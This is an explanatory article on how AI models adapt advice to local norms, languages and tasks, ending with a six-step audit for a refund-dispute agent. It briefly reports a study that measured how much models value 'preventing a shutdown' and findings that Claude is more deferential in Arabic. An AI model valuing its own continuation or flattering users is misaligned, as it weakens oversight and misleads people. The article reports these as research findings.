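Experiments in which people play against machines give mixed results. Niszczota and Antoniou cite Dvorak and colleagues (2025), who found that people demanded more when a language model made the offer. They also cite Borthakur and colleagues (2025), who found that people rejected low offers from an AI more often than from a human, but high offers less often. In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people minded low offers from a computer less than low offers from a person. Expectations may have changed as machines became more capable, but the experiments also differed in design.

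### When a user's wishes conflict with a local norm

Advice is hard to give when the user wants one thing and the people around them expect another. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built a test from such cases in *Whose Norms*. They took norms from two collections, the larger covering 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible personal preference that conflicts with each norm. For example, a guest at a dinner in India may be expected to wait for the host but want to start while the food is hot. The model being tested then chooses between following the norm and allowing the preference.

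The main comparison covered GPT-5.4-mini and five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B allowed a preference to override the norm most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral-7B nearly always chose the norm, even when both guest and host preferred to ignore it. Models set a norm aside more often for reasons of health or identity than for convenience.

The country in the scenario changed models' choices by 7.8%, while age changed them by 1% and gender by 0.7%. Models were more permissive in Western and Latin American settings and stricter in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. They were also stricter with locals than with foreigners. An Indian user who wants to break with custom at home may therefore get less support than a Canadian who wants to do the same.

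Borah and colleagues also gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States scenarios set in different countries, and asked what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. A model that presents "the Indian norm" as settled may therefore be describing how outsiders see India.

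GPT-5.4-mini picked the majority's answer most often, but no model was good at identifying which scenarios divide people. The highest correlation between variation in a model's answers and disagreement among people was 0.24. Asking models to answer as someone with the participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help. It reduced Qwen's average error in estimating the share of people who allowed the preference from 19 to 15 percentage points, but raised DeepSeek's from 9 to 13.

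The format of the question mattered too. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini were the most permissive models in the main test, but both followed the norm more often than people did on the questions that people answered. Mistral, the strictest in the main test, was among the closest to people on average. Deployers should test a model's advice in the format that users will see.

The test was in English and used invented preferences and only two options. A real adviser can suggest a compromise, such as asking the host whether it's all right to start. It can also explain the norm, say that local people disagree about it, and leave the choice to the user, which is close to the Overton target.

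### Does the user's language bring the right values?

Models behave differently depending on the language the user writes in, and a deployer might hope that they will pick up local values from it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three Claude models. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its answers expressed. The researchers combined these labels into four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

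Claude leaned more towards warmth, brevity and deference to the user in Arabic, and more towards rigour, depth and caution in English, where it challenged assumptions and corrected details more often. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of the plan's quality.

The study in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) compared Claude in Arabic with Claude in other languages, although the subheading describes Claude in Arabic as warmer than "other language models". It measured the values that answers express, so it doesn't show whether Claude would recommend a different bonus for Ana in Arabic. An auditor could check that, as well as whether a more deferential Claude agrees more readily with whatever split the manager proposes.

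*Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) studied political topics with 11 models and 16 languages. When models wrote a supposedly neutral passage, its position between the arguments for and against depended more on the language than on the model, with language explaining about five times as much of the systematic variance. Switching to another company's model would therefore do little to remove the differences between languages.

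But when a model's answers change with the language, they don't necessarily move closer to local values. The magazine The Argument asked models in six languages, including Hindi and Arabic, whether a son's education should come before a daughter's. The models strongly disagreed with the idea in every language, and mostly gave secular, liberal answers to other questions too. This is compatible with Wang's figure, which only compares the effect of language with the effect of choice of model, so both effects could be small. Tone and emphasis can also change while the answers to direct questions stay the same.

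Even with perfect averages for every country, a model could not reliably predict an individual user's preferences, because country explains only a small part of the variation in people's social preferences. Inferring someone's idea of fairness from their location or language is persona conditioning with a single label that the user can't see or correct. Location and language don't reliably identify a user's country either, since Arabic is spoken in many countries and the user may be a tourist or a migrant. If 60% of a country's managers want bonuses to reward output, an assistant that always applies that preference will consistently be wrong for the other 40%.

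### When is it worth asking?

The alternative is to ask, which takes the user's time. As a rough rule, asking is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a guess has a 40% chance of being wrong and answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. If a wrong guess would cost 20 dollars, the expected loss from guessing is 8 dollars, so the agent should ask. If it would cost 1 dollar, the expected loss is 40 cents and guessing is reasonable. An answer is worth more if the agent can reuse it. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so the agent should check again when an offer is close to the limit.

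Asking users for the lowest offer they will accept also creates a privacy risk, because the other side could exploit the answer. A selfish trader who would otherwise offer 34 dollars could offer 25 after learning the user's limit. The agent should therefore keep the limit out of its messages to the other side, and the company should not use it for anything else, such as pricing.

Inferring a profile from past conversations doesn't avoid this problem, because the profile can reveal the same thing without the user's consent. For an agent handling more than a small amount of money, the best approach is probably to ask one concrete question, such as whether the user would take 20 dollars out of 100 if refusing left both sides with nothing. An adviser often needs no personal information, because it can present several options and let the user pick.

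### The task also changes the answer

A model that passes a test in a bare question-and-answer format may behave differently inside a product. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. In some runs the model answered the question directly, and in others it made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

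One experiment had five models compare 15 countries on traits such as having a more interesting culture or being more democratic. Across every pair of tasks for each model and trait, the choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task also led to significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models.

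In another experiment, the researchers inferred how much models valued 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money and preventing a shutdown. The overall order hardly changed across five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the implied trade-offs did change. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, while the rates from any two tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

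A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what Reddit users would say, so these results don't prove that anything like an underlying preference has changed. Trhlik and colleagues leave that question open, but the answer makes little difference to a user who receives the result. The study didn't include games about sharing, but its results are a good reason for deployers to test a model on the actual task. The bare question isn't a neutral baseline, since all five models favoured richer countries more in that format than on average across the tasks.

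### What developers say about localization

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's policy on adapting its models to different countries and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. In ChatGPT, localization may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must specify what kind of information is missing and why.

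This policy builds on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for model behaviour. Under those rules, localization in ChatGPT should never override anything above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule, except to comply with the law. A model could set guidelines aside because of context, background knowledge or the user's history. OpenAI encouraged businesses that build products on its models to follow the same principle but didn't require it, which left them much of the responsibility.

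OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version covers how models should use conversations and memories to judge what a user prefers, and includes an instruction to follow relevant social norms. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document.

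Using a person's earlier statements is better than guessing from their country. But a rule about facts doesn't settle how to divide a bonus, and "relevant social norms" are hard to follow when local people disagree about them. OpenAI has reasons for leaving such choices open. It says that if a model obeyed only instructions the company considered good for society, OpenAI would have to judge morality very broadly.

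Anthropic says that Claude's constitution, which describes its intended values, doesn't specify how those values should vary between languages. The company doesn't yet know what causes the differences it found, or which of them users want. It suggests weighing the views of people who speak each language, and measuring the values that models express before and after release.

### An audit in six steps

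Take a marketplace that wants an agent to settle refund disputes for buyers in Kenya and Germany.

The first step is to pick the model's role. This model is an agent, so the standard is each buyer's own choice. If it also explains buyers' options to them, the company should audit that role separately.

**2. Collect local human data.** Published surveys describe a country's general population, which may differ from the marketplace's buyers. The company should show a sample of buyers in each country the kinds of offers the agent will face, with wording checked by local speakers. It should repeat some questions two weeks later to see how consistent people's answers are. A random sample of 400 gives any percentage to within about 5 points, but a stand-in needs more data (see step 4).

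**3. The company should run the tests in the finished product**, using the real system prompt, task and languages, with several wordings and the options in different orders. It should compare the agent's choices when the agent has no information about the buyer, when it has only the buyer's country, and when the buyer has set a limit. The agent is stereotyping if adding the country changes its choices much more than country changes real buyers' choices.

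**4. Set pass marks before seeing the results.** The marks below are suggestions, and higher stakes call for stricter ones.

| Role | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Views about an issue that the answer mentions | Every view held by at least 10% of local participants |
| Adviser | Same request in each language | Same options and same facts |
| Agent | Offers below the user's limit | None accepted in 300 tries |
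| Agent | Offers at or above the limit | None rejected in 300 tries |
| Stand-in | Share of people choosing each option | Within 5 percentage points, including in each group that the decision affects |
| Stand-in | Compression ratio, if comparing societies | Between 0.8 and 1.25 |

An agent that makes no mistakes in 300 independent tries probably has a true error rate below 1% on such offers, because an agent with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 300 tries only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

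If a model is to stand in for human respondents, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between its figure and the human figure should lie within the 5-point margin. On an evenly split question, a simulation that matched the population perfectly would pass this test only about 28% of the time if 400 people were surveyed, because the human figure is uncertain, and about 87% of the time if 1,000 were.

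**5. A model can meet the pass marks and still fail in other ways.** Warning signs include a model that gives the same answer in every run, changes its decision when only the language changes, or recognizes the game from published research. The company should also read a sample of the agent's messages to check that it never reveals a buyer's limit. For stand-ins, an auditor should check whether a good overall match hides opposite errors in two groups.

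**6. What to do about each failure.** If the agent accepts offers below the limit, the company can block them with ordinary code, which is more reliable than adding another instruction to the prompt. If the agent guesses limits badly, it should ask for them. An adviser that misstates local norms should stop inferring them from the user's country and present several options, or refer the user to someone local. A stand-in that fails can still help to pilot a questionnaire, but the final figures should come from real people.

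If the agent passes the audit in Germany but fails it in Kenya, the company should launch only in Germany until it has fixed the problem and tested the fix on new cases. It should repeat the audit whenever the model or the system prompt changes, since Affonso found that a model's successor can behave very differently.
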